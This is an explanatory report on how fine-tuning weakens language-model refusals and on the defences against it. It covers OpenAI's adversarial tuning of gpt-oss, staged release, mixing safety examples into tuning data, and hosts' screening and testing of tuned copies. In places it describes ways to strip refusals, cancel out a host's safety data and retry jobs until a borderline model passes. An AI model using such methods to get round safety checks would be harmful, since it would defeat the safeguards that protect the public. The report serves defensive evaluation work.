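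The team imagined a much more capable attacker than the one who spent 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialized data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's best training methods.

The team tuned one version of the model to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team therefore assumes that an attacker will get past the refusals, and measures what the model can do without them. A host that tunes gpt-oss for the telephone company can't treat these results as evidence that the chatbot will keep refusing to help callers read an ex-partner's messages.

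Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which a model reaches in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards.

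| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
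| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Average of four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss above the human expert baseline on the long written answers, but not on finding errors in protocols, where the baseline was 54 percent.

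Fine-tuning for hacking improved the model very little. The tuned model scored slightly higher on professional-level security puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was still below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the team gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed these failures mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches. Newer models may not share those weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning for hacking would do to a model released today.

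The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but did not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's account of the release, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights, though Wallace and colleagues stress that OpenAI also weighed other evidence.

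### What outside reviewers contributed

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to SecureBio, computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent.

Some of these changes affected the results. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also strengthened its simulated attack in the area where the model was furthest from expert performance. It reported how much of a low score came from refusals and how much from a lack of ability.

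METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, describes a narrow review. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to the confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

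METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. The study is reassuring only if o3 is below that threshold, but o3 had already beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. METR asked what results would make a model High, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see that the tuned gpt-oss generally did worse than o3 in biology, but can't check how close either model came to the High threshold.

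### Tampering tests on newer models

In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Most technical reports didn't cover tampering, and the field had no standard procedure for testing it.

Thinking Machines has since published an account of such tests on two models it released in July 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and on hacking. It found that they gave no help beyond what comparable open-weight models already offered. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, including the safety research group FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in the same subjects.

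This is a change from what Casper and colleagues found, but Thinking Machines disclosed much less than OpenAI had. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" and gives the overall conclusion, but no scores for them. The attack also seems to have been milder. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, which corresponds to the first of OpenAI's tuned versions, but not training them to get better at biology or hacking. The milder test is still informative, because removing refusals accounted for part of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests, but it is further from the worst case.

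*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. It would require the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for models well below the frontier. It also calls for new tests when a developer makes a material change, such as giving the model new tools.

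Size offers the largest models some protection because few people own the equipment to fine-tune them. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and running it at full precision takes at least 2 terabytes of memory across a cluster of graphics chips. But Tse and colleagues point out that one well-resourced group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't do so themselves.

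### Why the result is only a lower bound

A worst-case test tries some of the attacks that a real attacker might use. Write $C(m, a)$ for the dangerous ability of model $m$ after attack $a$, $T$ for the set of attacks that the developer tried, and $A_t$ for the attacks available to outsiders at time $t$. If outsiders can eventually do everything the developer did, then

$$\max_{a \in T} C(m, a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_t} C(m, a)$$

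The left side stays fixed after the developer publishes its results, but the right side can rise as long as people keep improving fine-tuning methods, datasets and the tools that models use. Because somebody could find a better attack later, Tse and colleagues are too generous when they say that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound on worst-case behavior than ordinary tests do.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which their attack may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker could also make more attempts at each task. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional security puzzles. That many attempts may be feasible for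 someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

Casper and colleagues add that simple changes to a model can sometimes bring out abilities well beyond what its developer advertised, and that nobody yet knows which attacks a test has to include. This objection applies less to OpenAI's study than to most, at least for the first months after release, because the study simulated an attacker with a multimillion-dollar budget and used OpenAI's internal training methods. OpenAI's advantage over outsiders shrinks with time.

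### Comparing a model with what is already available

The usual reply is that a developer should judge the added, or marginal, risk of a release. In the same notation, this is

$$\Delta_t = \max_{a \in A_t} C(\text{new model}, a) - \max_{a \in A_t} C(\text{best model already available}, a)$$

A better fine-tuning method discovered next year would probably raise the worst-case capability of both the new model and the older one, since an attacker could apply it to either. The gap between them should change less than either model's capability does. If a new model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, withholding it won't stop them.

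Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the three rival open-weight models. This made the comparison cautious, since gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. The comparison with o3 is less helpful on this point, because OpenAI can still cut off o3 users it catches misusing the model.

Test scores can also miss some of the added risk. Two models with the same biology score may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

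A more serious problem is that the best available model keeps changing. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer reasonably decides that 3 points is too little to matter. After ten releases the score has risen by 30 points, though nobody approved an increase of that size. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about this.

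The baseline has risen quickly. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1 and reported that Ergo had beaten GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, closed models of the previous generation, on Amazon's private tests of real-world tasks. Those tests don't measure dangerous abilities, but a developer that compares its next model with Ergo will be using a much more capable baseline than OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

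Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on risk, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans to reduce the risk. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, even if similar models were already available.

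An absolute limit could soon make releases much harder to justify. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace, and say that releasing them safely will then probably require new methods. They cite TAR and Booster among the candidates, but neither has yet withstood a full-strength attack.

### Hosting first and publishing later

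Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can first offer the model through its own service. During that time, the developer has the same control over the model as a closed vendor. If testers find a serious problem, the developer can retrain the model, replace it on its servers or decide not to publish the weights.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws, while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It announced a two-week delay on August 14, 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, and Z.ai later published the weights. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab publicly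 gave safety as the reason for delaying open weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models and have set no end date for restricting access.

Thinking Machines also held back Inkling-Small for about two weeks in July while it finished testing. It describes a longer staged release, in which a developer could give defenders early access to the model, then let vetted groups fine-tune it, then offer the public monitored access, and finally publish the weights. It does not think every model should reach the last stage.

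Hosted fine-tuning is especially useful as a stage before release because it shows the developer what customers' data does to the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it this way would typically not want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to observe realistic misuse. A developer running a permanent service would want to restrict it. If the telephone company had tuned Inkling 2 Small in the week before Thinking Machines published the weights, its 20 bad dialogues could have shown Thinking Machines how easily an ordinary customer's file weakens the model's refusals. Thinking Machines could then have hardened the model and tested it again.

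A determined attacker who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks has less reason to take part, because they can wait and then work unobserved. The hosted stage will therefore reveal accidents and careless misuse more readily than the attacks that worst-case tests simulate. Two weeks is also very little time to act on the findings. OpenAI allowed up to 14 business days to carry out a single recommendation from the gpt-oss reviewers, and retraining a large model could take longer.

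The delay can still have lasting benefits. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Any that the projects fixed before the weights came out would stay fixed, even after attackers removed the model's refusals.

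## Adding safety examples to a customer's tuning run

The simplest change a company can make to a fine-tuning job is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's file, so that training keeps rewarding refusals while the model learns the task. A closed vendor might do this better than a host, because it still has the examples used to train the model to refuse.

### What the extra examples do

The objective of an ordinary supervised job has no term for refusing harmful requests. Mixing adds one:

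$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_s(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss on the customer's examples, $L_s$ is again the loss on refusals, and $\lambda$ sets how much the refusals count. If the company shuffles $n$ safety examples into a file of $m$ customer examples and weights every example equally, $\lambda$ equals $n/m$.

Suppose a host adds 30 safety examples to the telephone company's 1,000 dialogues, so that $\lambda$ is 0.03. With batches of 16, a refusal appears about once every two batches. Some examples should resemble help-desk calls, such as one where a caller asks for an ex-partner's messages and the employee declines. Others should cover subjects that never come up at a telephone company, such as malware, because tuning can weaken refusals on those subjects too. The host might also add helpful answers to a few similar but harmless requests,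 such as one from a caller who has forgotten her own voicemail PIN. Otherwise the chatbot could learn to refuse anything about voicemail.

The file still contains the 20 bad dialogues, which train the model to comply. In the simplest case, all 20 contain the same request as the 30 refusals. The loss is then lowest when the model refuses that request 60 percent of the time, because 30 of the 50 answers are refusals. Raising that to 95 percent would take 380 refusals, more than a quarter of the enlarged file, and the chatbot might start turning away callers with ordinary problems. These figures are only a rough guide, because real requests vary and a short job doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Still, finding and deleting the bad dialogues seems more efficient than outnumbering them. Antibody's reweighting is another way to reduce their influence, whereas plain mixing leaves the weight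 of each bad dialogue unchanged.

### SafeInstr and Lisa

The two best-known versions of this defense date from before 2025, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines for newer methods. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced SafeInstr, which simply mixes safety examples into the tuning data. They took harmful questions from a public collection, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, and added the pairs to a set of everyday instructions. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the data, made the tuned models much safer with little effect on standard tests of ability. With too many, the models began refusing harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. The starting models had no safety training, so the experiment shows that a small share of examples can teach a model to refuse, but not whether it can preserve refusals the model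 already has.

Lisa, which Tiansheng Huang's group at Georgia Tech published in 2024, keeps the two kinds of data apart. It works like this:

1. Train the model for some steps on safety examples alone.
2. Switch to the customer's examples and train for some steps on those.
3. Switch back, and repeat until the job ends.
4. In each phase, add a penalty for moving the weights far from where the previous phase left them.

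During the customer's phase, the objective is

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ stands for the weights at the end of the last safety phase. The safety phase uses the same formula with the roles reversed. A company will usually want to spend most of the steps on the customer's data, and without the penalty, the weights could drift too far during that phase for a short safety phase to bring them back. If $\rho$ is very large, however, the weights hardly move and the customer gets a model that has learned little.

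Newer tests of Lisa have produced mixed results. In the BECON experiment, it cut harmful answers by about three-quarters when a fifth of the customer's file was harmful. But when Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 2 on harmless database queries in *Safety at One Shot*, Lisa cut harmful answers only from 15.4 to 12.0 percent. In both tests, Lisa also made the model worse at the customer's task. The two teams used different data and settings, and each was comparing Lisa with its own method.

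### One refusal after the job

Zhang and colleagues claim that a single well-chosen refusal can restore a model's safety training. They train the tuned copy on that one example for ten epochs after the customer's job finishes, rather than mixing it into the customer's data, so their method is a post-tuning defense.

To choose the example, they assembled 256 harmful requests and had the original Llama 2 chat model write the refusals. They then searched for a refusal that would move the tuned model's behavior on harmful prompts back toward the original model's without changing its behavior on the customer's task. The example they selected pairs a question about bypassing system security checks with a short refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines.

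In one test, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 1.5 to 96.7 percent. Training on the one refusal then cut that share to zero and lowered the score on database queries only from 97.3 to 97.1. The method also worked after 1,000 harmful examples. Mistral and Qwen models returned to slightly below their original rates, though Mistral still answered about 17 percent of harmful prompts.

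Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients of refusals and harmful examples. In four models, the 20 strongest components of a refusal's gradient made up 86 to 95 percent of its squared size. The gradient of one general refusal pointed in nearly the same directions as that of the whole set of refusals, and nearly opposite to those of harmful examples. A second or a hundredth refusal would therefore add little. The choice of example still matters, because some refusals are too specific. After 100 harmful examples, a refusal about malware left Llama 2 answering 16.4 percent of harmful prompts, compared with at most 0.3 percent for three general refusals.

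The table gives their results for Llama 2 after tuning on the harmless database queries. STAR-DSS, a 2025 method, adjusts the training signal token by token.

| Method | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Score on database queries | Extra computing (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 99.4 | None |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9 | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0 | 99.0 | 2.45 |
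| One refusal after the job | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.02 |

If these results hold up, they weaken a common argument against repairing models after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues object that repeating safety training after a job is expensive and could undo the customer's tuning. Training on one refusal takes a minute or two of computing, and in these tests it preserved the model's performance on the customer's task.

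The results don't justify adding just one refusal to the telephone company's file. Zhang and colleagues train on the refusal alone, whereas in a mix of 1,001 examples, $\lambda$ would be 0.001 and the other 1,000 examples would keep changing the weights in other ways. When they used more refusals after the tuning job, safety hardly improved and the score on database queries fell noticeably. The score might fall less with mixing, because the model would still be training on the customer's own examples.

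Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, a problem that appeared with SafeInstr. They measured performance on database queries, school math, dialogue summaries and two general tests. The telephone company would want to know whether a chatbot trained ten times on one refusal about security checks will still help a customer who is locked out of her account.

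### What a closed vendor has that a host lacks

A closed vendor has three things a host normally lacks: the original safety data, knowledge of how it trained the model, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence about whether the original data is needed, because they never used it. They repaired models they had tuned on 100 harmful examples, taking the refusal either from one of three public datasets or from text written by one of four language models. With every refusal tested, both repaired Llama models answered less than 1 percent of harmful prompts. Qwen answered between 9.8 and 11.7 percent and Mistral between 14.1 and 19.6 percent, with no clear advantage for either kind of source. The comparison between sources may be weaker than it looks, because the answers the paper prints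 for Mistral and Qwen are identical to those it prints for two of the public datasets.

They repaired OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with even less access, using only OpenAI's tuning service, without the model's weights or safety data. After tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model answered 96.4 percent of harmful prompts. Training it on ten refusals, the smallest file the service accepts, reduced this to zero, so the original safety data couldn't have done better on that test. The result was the same whether the refusals came from public data or from a language model.

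A company that hosts open-weight models is in a stronger position than these researchers were with GPT-4.1, because it has the original model. Before a tuning job starts, the company can ask that model a few thousand harmful questions and save its refusals, then do the same with harmless questions and save its ordinary good answers. This also avoids the licensing problem with BeaverTails, though the company would have to check what the model's license permits.

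The developer's original safety data could still work better than a substitute for behavior that a host wouldn't think to ask about. The tests use blunt requests that a model should nearly always refuse. The original data may also cover questions about medicines, self-harm or security research, where a good answer depends on the details and a flat refusal can be a mistake. One general refusal seems unlikely to restore that kind of judgment. Researchers would need to compare original and substitute data on such questions to find out how much an ordinary host loses by not having the original data.

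Knowing how the model was trained probably helps less. A vendor knows the proportions of its training data and which refusals were hardest to teach, so it needs fewer trials to choose $\lambda$ and the examples. A host can learn much of this by trying several mixtures, and a developer could publish the rest.

With an intermediate checkpoint, a vendor could train on the customer's data first and do the safety training last, so that no later job weakens the model's refusals. The vendor would have to repeat the safety training for each job, which Huang and colleagues describe as taking a lot of compute. A repair after the job that took little compute would make this repetition less necessary. Some open-weight developers also publish earlier checkpoints. Meta released Llama 3 8B both with and without safety training, so a host could try the same order using its own safety data.

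### Whether to keep the safety data secret

Keeping the safety data private could stop a customer from canceling it out. A customer who knew which 30 refusals the host planned to add could upload the same 30 questions with harmful answers, and each pair would push the weights in roughly opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this. They added the exact question from their repair example to the 100 harmful ones, paired with a harmful answer. The repair worked as well as before, reducing the rate on Llama 3.1 from 95.8 percent to zero. The order helps because the model trains on the refusal after the customer's data. In a mixed job the two would compete throughout, so secrecy might matter more, but researchers don't seem to have tested that directly.

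A host can also keep its data secret, by writing new examples for each job or drawing them at random from a large pool, so secrecy is not an advantage unique to closed vendors. Secrecy is probably more useful for the questions a company uses to test the finished copy, because a customer who knew them could train the model to refuse only those.

### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon keeps the weights of its Nova models private but sells a service, Nova Forge, that lets customers mix Amazon's training data with their own. *Amazon Nova Forge*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, calls these "open training" models. Customers can start from checkpoints saved at several stages of Nova's training and blend in Amazon's data at each stage. They have to apply for access, and the Nova team confirms each subscription by email, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*.

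Amazon sorts its data into categories such as chat, code, planning and "rai", for responsible AI, which covers safety. In AWS's guide to supervised fine-tuning on Nova Forge, the sample settings for the first generation of Nova models draw half of the mix from the customer and half from Amazon. Safety makes up 1 percent of Amazon's half. If these percentages refer to numbers of examples, the telephone company's job would combine its own 1,000 dialogues with 1,000 examples from Amazon. Amazon's examples would include 510 for chat and 10 for safety, half as many as the company's 20 bad dialogues. The sample settings for Nova 2 include a second safety category and would supply 15 safety examples. The Nova 2 settings for jobs that include images and video list no safety category.

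Ten examples may be enough if the customer starts from the finished Nova model, which already refuses harmful requests. Amazon's chat examples might also keep the model's behavior close to the original. But customers set the percentages themselves, and the sample in AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* takes 70 percent of the data from the customer and the rest from code and math, with none from the safety category.

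Mixing is also optional. AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to skip it and tune the finished model directly. The telephone company, which wants a chatbot for billing and broken routers, would probably follow that advice and add no safety examples.

For customers who also want to keep the model's general ability, AWS recommends mixing in its data and starting from an earlier checkpoint instead of the finished model. Amazon does its safety training in the last stage, so the earlier checkpoints haven't had it, and a model built this way learns its refusals from whatever safety data the customer includes. Starting from an intermediate checkpoint can therefore be less safe than starting from an ordinary downloaded chat model, unless the customer chooses the mix with safety in mind.

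#### What Amazon says mixing preserves

AWS says in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that mixing greatly reduces forgetting and helps preserve core intelligence, the ability to follow instructions, and "safety benefits". The post gives no figures for any of these.

Amazon has published figures for general ability. In AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence*, a team of its scientists in China tuned Nova 2 Lite to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories, using 14,511 training examples. They changed all the model's weights. The F1 score measures how well the model assigned the categories, and HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college that republished the post, gives the results in full:

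| Model | MMLU accuracy | F1 score on the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite before tuning | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite tuned on the comments alone | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nova 2 Lite tuned on three parts comments to one part Amazon data | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B tuned on the comments alone | 0.004 | 0.55 |

Mixing preserved nearly all of Nova's general knowledge but reduced the improvement on the customer's task by about a third. The Qwen result is far below the 25 percent expected from guessing because the model answered exam questions in the format it had learned for customer comments. Some of Nova's drop to 0.47 may have the same cause.

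The team didn't report how often any of the models refused harmful requests. MMLU accuracy is a poor substitute, since attackers have removed the refusals from gpt-oss and many smaller models with little loss of general ability. A Nova model that scores 0.74 on MMLU could have kept its refusals or lost most of them.

The team also didn't tune Qwen on a mix of customer data and public data, so the test doesn't show whether a host without the original training data could get the same benefit. It shows that some general data is much better than none, but not that the data has to be Amazon's.

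#### Who can loosen the content settings

Nova models also have runtime controls, which moderate the model's answers during use and don't depend on the tuned weights. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that customers with an approved business use could loosen these controls in four areas. The tuning guide defines the areas as safety (which includes weapons and drugs), sensitive content, fairness, and security (which includes malware). Customers must ask an AWS account manager, and can loosen the controls for security alone, the other three areas together, or all four. This option is available only for the first-generation models Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Nobody can turn off certain controls, such as those that protect children and privacy.

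Some businesses have good reasons to ask for looser settings. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* quotes Reddit's chief technology officer on using Nova Forge to moderate content, and a moderation model has to process text that an ordinary chatbot might refuse to discuss. For customers with looser settings, AWS recommends starting from a checkpoint without safety training and adjusting the share of safety data to fit their needs. These customers can then have both a model with few learned refusals and weaker filters around it, so safety depends heavily on how carefully Amazon reviews each request.

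AWS tells customers that safety is a shared responsibility and leaves them to test the finished model and decide whether the results are good enough. The telephone company could have access to all of Amazon's safety data and still launch its chatbot without using any of it.

### Customers who write their own training loop

Mixing in safety examples works only if the company running the job controls what goes into each training step. Many companies now sell access to computers and let customers control those steps. Together AI tells customers, "You write the training loop" (*Together Post-Training*). On Tinker, customers supply their own code, loss function and rewards (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026).

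Amazon offers this option too, for customers who want a custom algorithm. Customers can also tune Amazon's open-weight Ergo model and other developers' models, such as Gemma and Qwen, but AWS describes blending in Amazon's own data only for Nova. Amazon trained Ergo and presumably has the model's training data, so a company can have the original data and still not offer it to customers.

A host could change such a product so that its servers insert a safety batch after every few of the customer's steps. Customers might object because they would no longer know exactly what their model was trained on, and researchers' experiments would be harder to interpret. A short round of refusal training after the last step would interfere less, but the host would have to run it before the customer downloads the tuned copy.

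## Checks that any company running the tuning job can use

A company can decide whose fine-tuning jobs it runs, which data it accepts and what happens to the tuned copy, even if it had no part in training the model. Microsoft didn't train OpenAI's models, but it already screens and tests them on Azure. Companies that host open-weight models can run the same checks, but they publish much less about their checks than Microsoft and OpenAI do.

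### Opening an account

A company can vet customers before they upload any data, and admitting them gradually gives it time to ask what they plan to train. When Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025, customers had to join a waitlist, according to the news article *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. SiliconANGLE (2025) named researchers at Stanford and at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, among the first users.

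The written conditions for an account are much less demanding. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers must give accurate account details, may not share their access keys without permission and must not be on a sanctions list. Together AI requires users to be at least 13 and to provide accurate billing information. These conditions could help a company identify a customer after something goes wrong, but they would not keep out a fraudster with a working credit card.

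OpenAI has tightened its rules on who can fine-tune because it is closing its self-serve platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7, 2026. Since July 2, an organization must also have used a tuned model within the past 60 days to start a new job. Every remaining customer therefore has a history with OpenAI, but that doesn't guarantee that the customer prepares its training data carefully.

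### Screening the customer's file

Azure checks a customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts, as described in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If it finds such content above a set severity level, the job fails. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have customized their other content filters.

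The telephone company's 20 bad dialogues could easily pass this check. In one, a polite employee helps a caller read an ex-partner's messages, and the dialogue contains no violence, sex, hate or self-harm. A host could improve the screen for this customer by adding categories for fraud and privacy. It could also have a language model read every dialogue, which would total about half a million tokens at 500 tokens per dialogue.

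According to Together AI's *Data preparation* guide, customers can check before uploading that a file uses the right text encoding, has enough examples and is no larger than 100 gigabytes. After the upload, Together's servers check the file's structure, such as whether user and assistant messages alternate. The guide doesn't mention screening for harmful content, although Together may do more than it publishes.

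Together AI also prohibits customers from sending it financial information or sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers. Transcripts of callers passing credit checks probably break this rule, but a format check wouldn't detect that. Thinking Machines reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to review what customers upload, by hand or automatically, so customers can't assume it has reviewed their data.

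Together lets customers upload text already converted into token numbers. A screening tool would have to convert these numbers back into text before checking it. Customers can also give each example a weight that scales its effect on training. Together offers these weights for customers' own purposes, but a host could use the same mechanism to reduce the influence of dialogues it finds suspicious, much as Antibody does.

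Even a perfect screen for harmful content wouldn't prevent the damage that harmless data can do. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small open-weight models on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety-related questions. Both datasets made both models substantially more harmful. Tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on how far the answers differ from what the model would have written, which a content screen doesn't measure. A host can't substitute the model's own answers, because customers pay for tuning to get different ones.

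### Limits on the settings

A company can also limit how far a job may move the weights by capping the number of training steps, the learning rate or the size of the adapter. Such limits helped hardened models in some TamperBench tests, where the weakened attack lasted at most 64 steps.

The limits companies publish are much looser. For jobs that change all the weights, AWS allows between 1 and 100 epochs and learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.0001. With 100 epochs and batches of 16, the telephone company could train on its 1,000 dialogues for about 6,250 steps. AWS probably set these ranges to keep customers from ruining their models or wasting computing, and they leave plenty of room to weaken refusals.

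Fireworks AI, another host, limits the size of LoRA adapters. The maximum rank depends on the base model and goes up to 128, and the company's command-line tool defaults to 8. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers, and rank 128 means training about a million, or 6 percent as many as the matrix contains. A smaller adapter limits how much a job can change the model, but researchers have removed refusals with LoRA many times, and Fireworks also supports jobs that train all the weights.

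A host could keep its default limits tight and let customers ask for more. The telephone company would probably be satisfied with three epochs. A customer who wanted 50 could explain why, and the host could test that tuned copy more thoroughly. The host would need to experiment to set the default, because a safe number of steps for one model and dataset could be too many for another.

### Testing the tuned copy

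After a tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including self-harm, hate, violence, propaganda, sensitive data, several kinds of sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if it misses the pass threshold in any category, and tells the customer which categories it failed so they can improve the data and try again. OpenAI's guide doesn't include the thresholds or the number of questions. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests.

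Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and scores the answers in the same four categories that it uses for training data. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training.

OpenAI's test seems more likely to catch a problem with the telephone company's chatbot, because helping a caller pass a credit check under another name would fall under OpenAI's category for illegal acts but not clearly under any of Microsoft's four. Microsoft's test could still catch the problem if the chatbot had stopped refusing harmful requests in general. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, tuned models also complied with kinds of requests that their training examples hadn't covered, so such a chatbot might well answer questions about violence too.

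A host could copy both tests if it had harmful questions, a way to judge the answers and the power to withhold a model that fails. Published benchmarks can supply the questions and the judge. For example, SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and comes with a small language model for judging answers. A host would still need some private questions, because customers could prepare a model to pass the public ones.

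In the documents cited here, neither Together AI nor Thinking Machines Lab sets a safety standard that a tuned copy must meet before a customer can use it. Together AI's *Overview* of its fine-tuning service covers uploading data, training, and deploying or downloading the result, but doesn't mention a safety test. Thinking Machines Lab disclaims responsibility for the models that customers create and says any evaluations on its service are for the customer's information.

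A company also has to decide which checkpoints of the tuned model to test. OpenAI saves one at the end of every epoch and lets customers use any of the last three. These can differ in how often they refuse, so testing only the final one could miss a less safe checkpoint that the customer prefers.

### How much a safety score can vary

Tuning the same model twice on the same data can produce noticeably different safety scores. Fraser and colleagues showed this with 150 tuned checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They repeated each tuning job five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They then measured the share of SORRY-Bench requests that each checkpoint fulfilled.

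In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled either 73 or 82 percent of the 440 requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the researchers tested one unchanged model repeatedly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This variation was generally larger for tuned models than for the originals. More random word choice raised the Llama models' average harmfulness but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

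Any sensible threshold would block a model that fulfills either 73 or 82 percent of unsafe requests. The variation matters for models close to the threshold, where luck could decide the result. Suppose that a borderline job has a 30 percent chance of producing a copy that passes. If the customer can run the job three times, the chance that at least one copy passes is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

A customer could do this innocently by following the advice to adjust the data and try again. A company can reduce the problem by testing each copy several times, requiring a clear margin below the threshold, and taking earlier failures into account.

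Good models can also fail by chance. If an acceptable model has a 1 percent chance of failing in each of 13 independent categories, it has about a 12 percent chance of failing at least one. A company that adds categories to catch more kinds of harm therefore needs more questions in each to avoid turning away honest customers. The same variation makes defenses hard to compare, since a difference of a few percentage points between two methods could disappear with another seed.

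### Auditing the data and the model together

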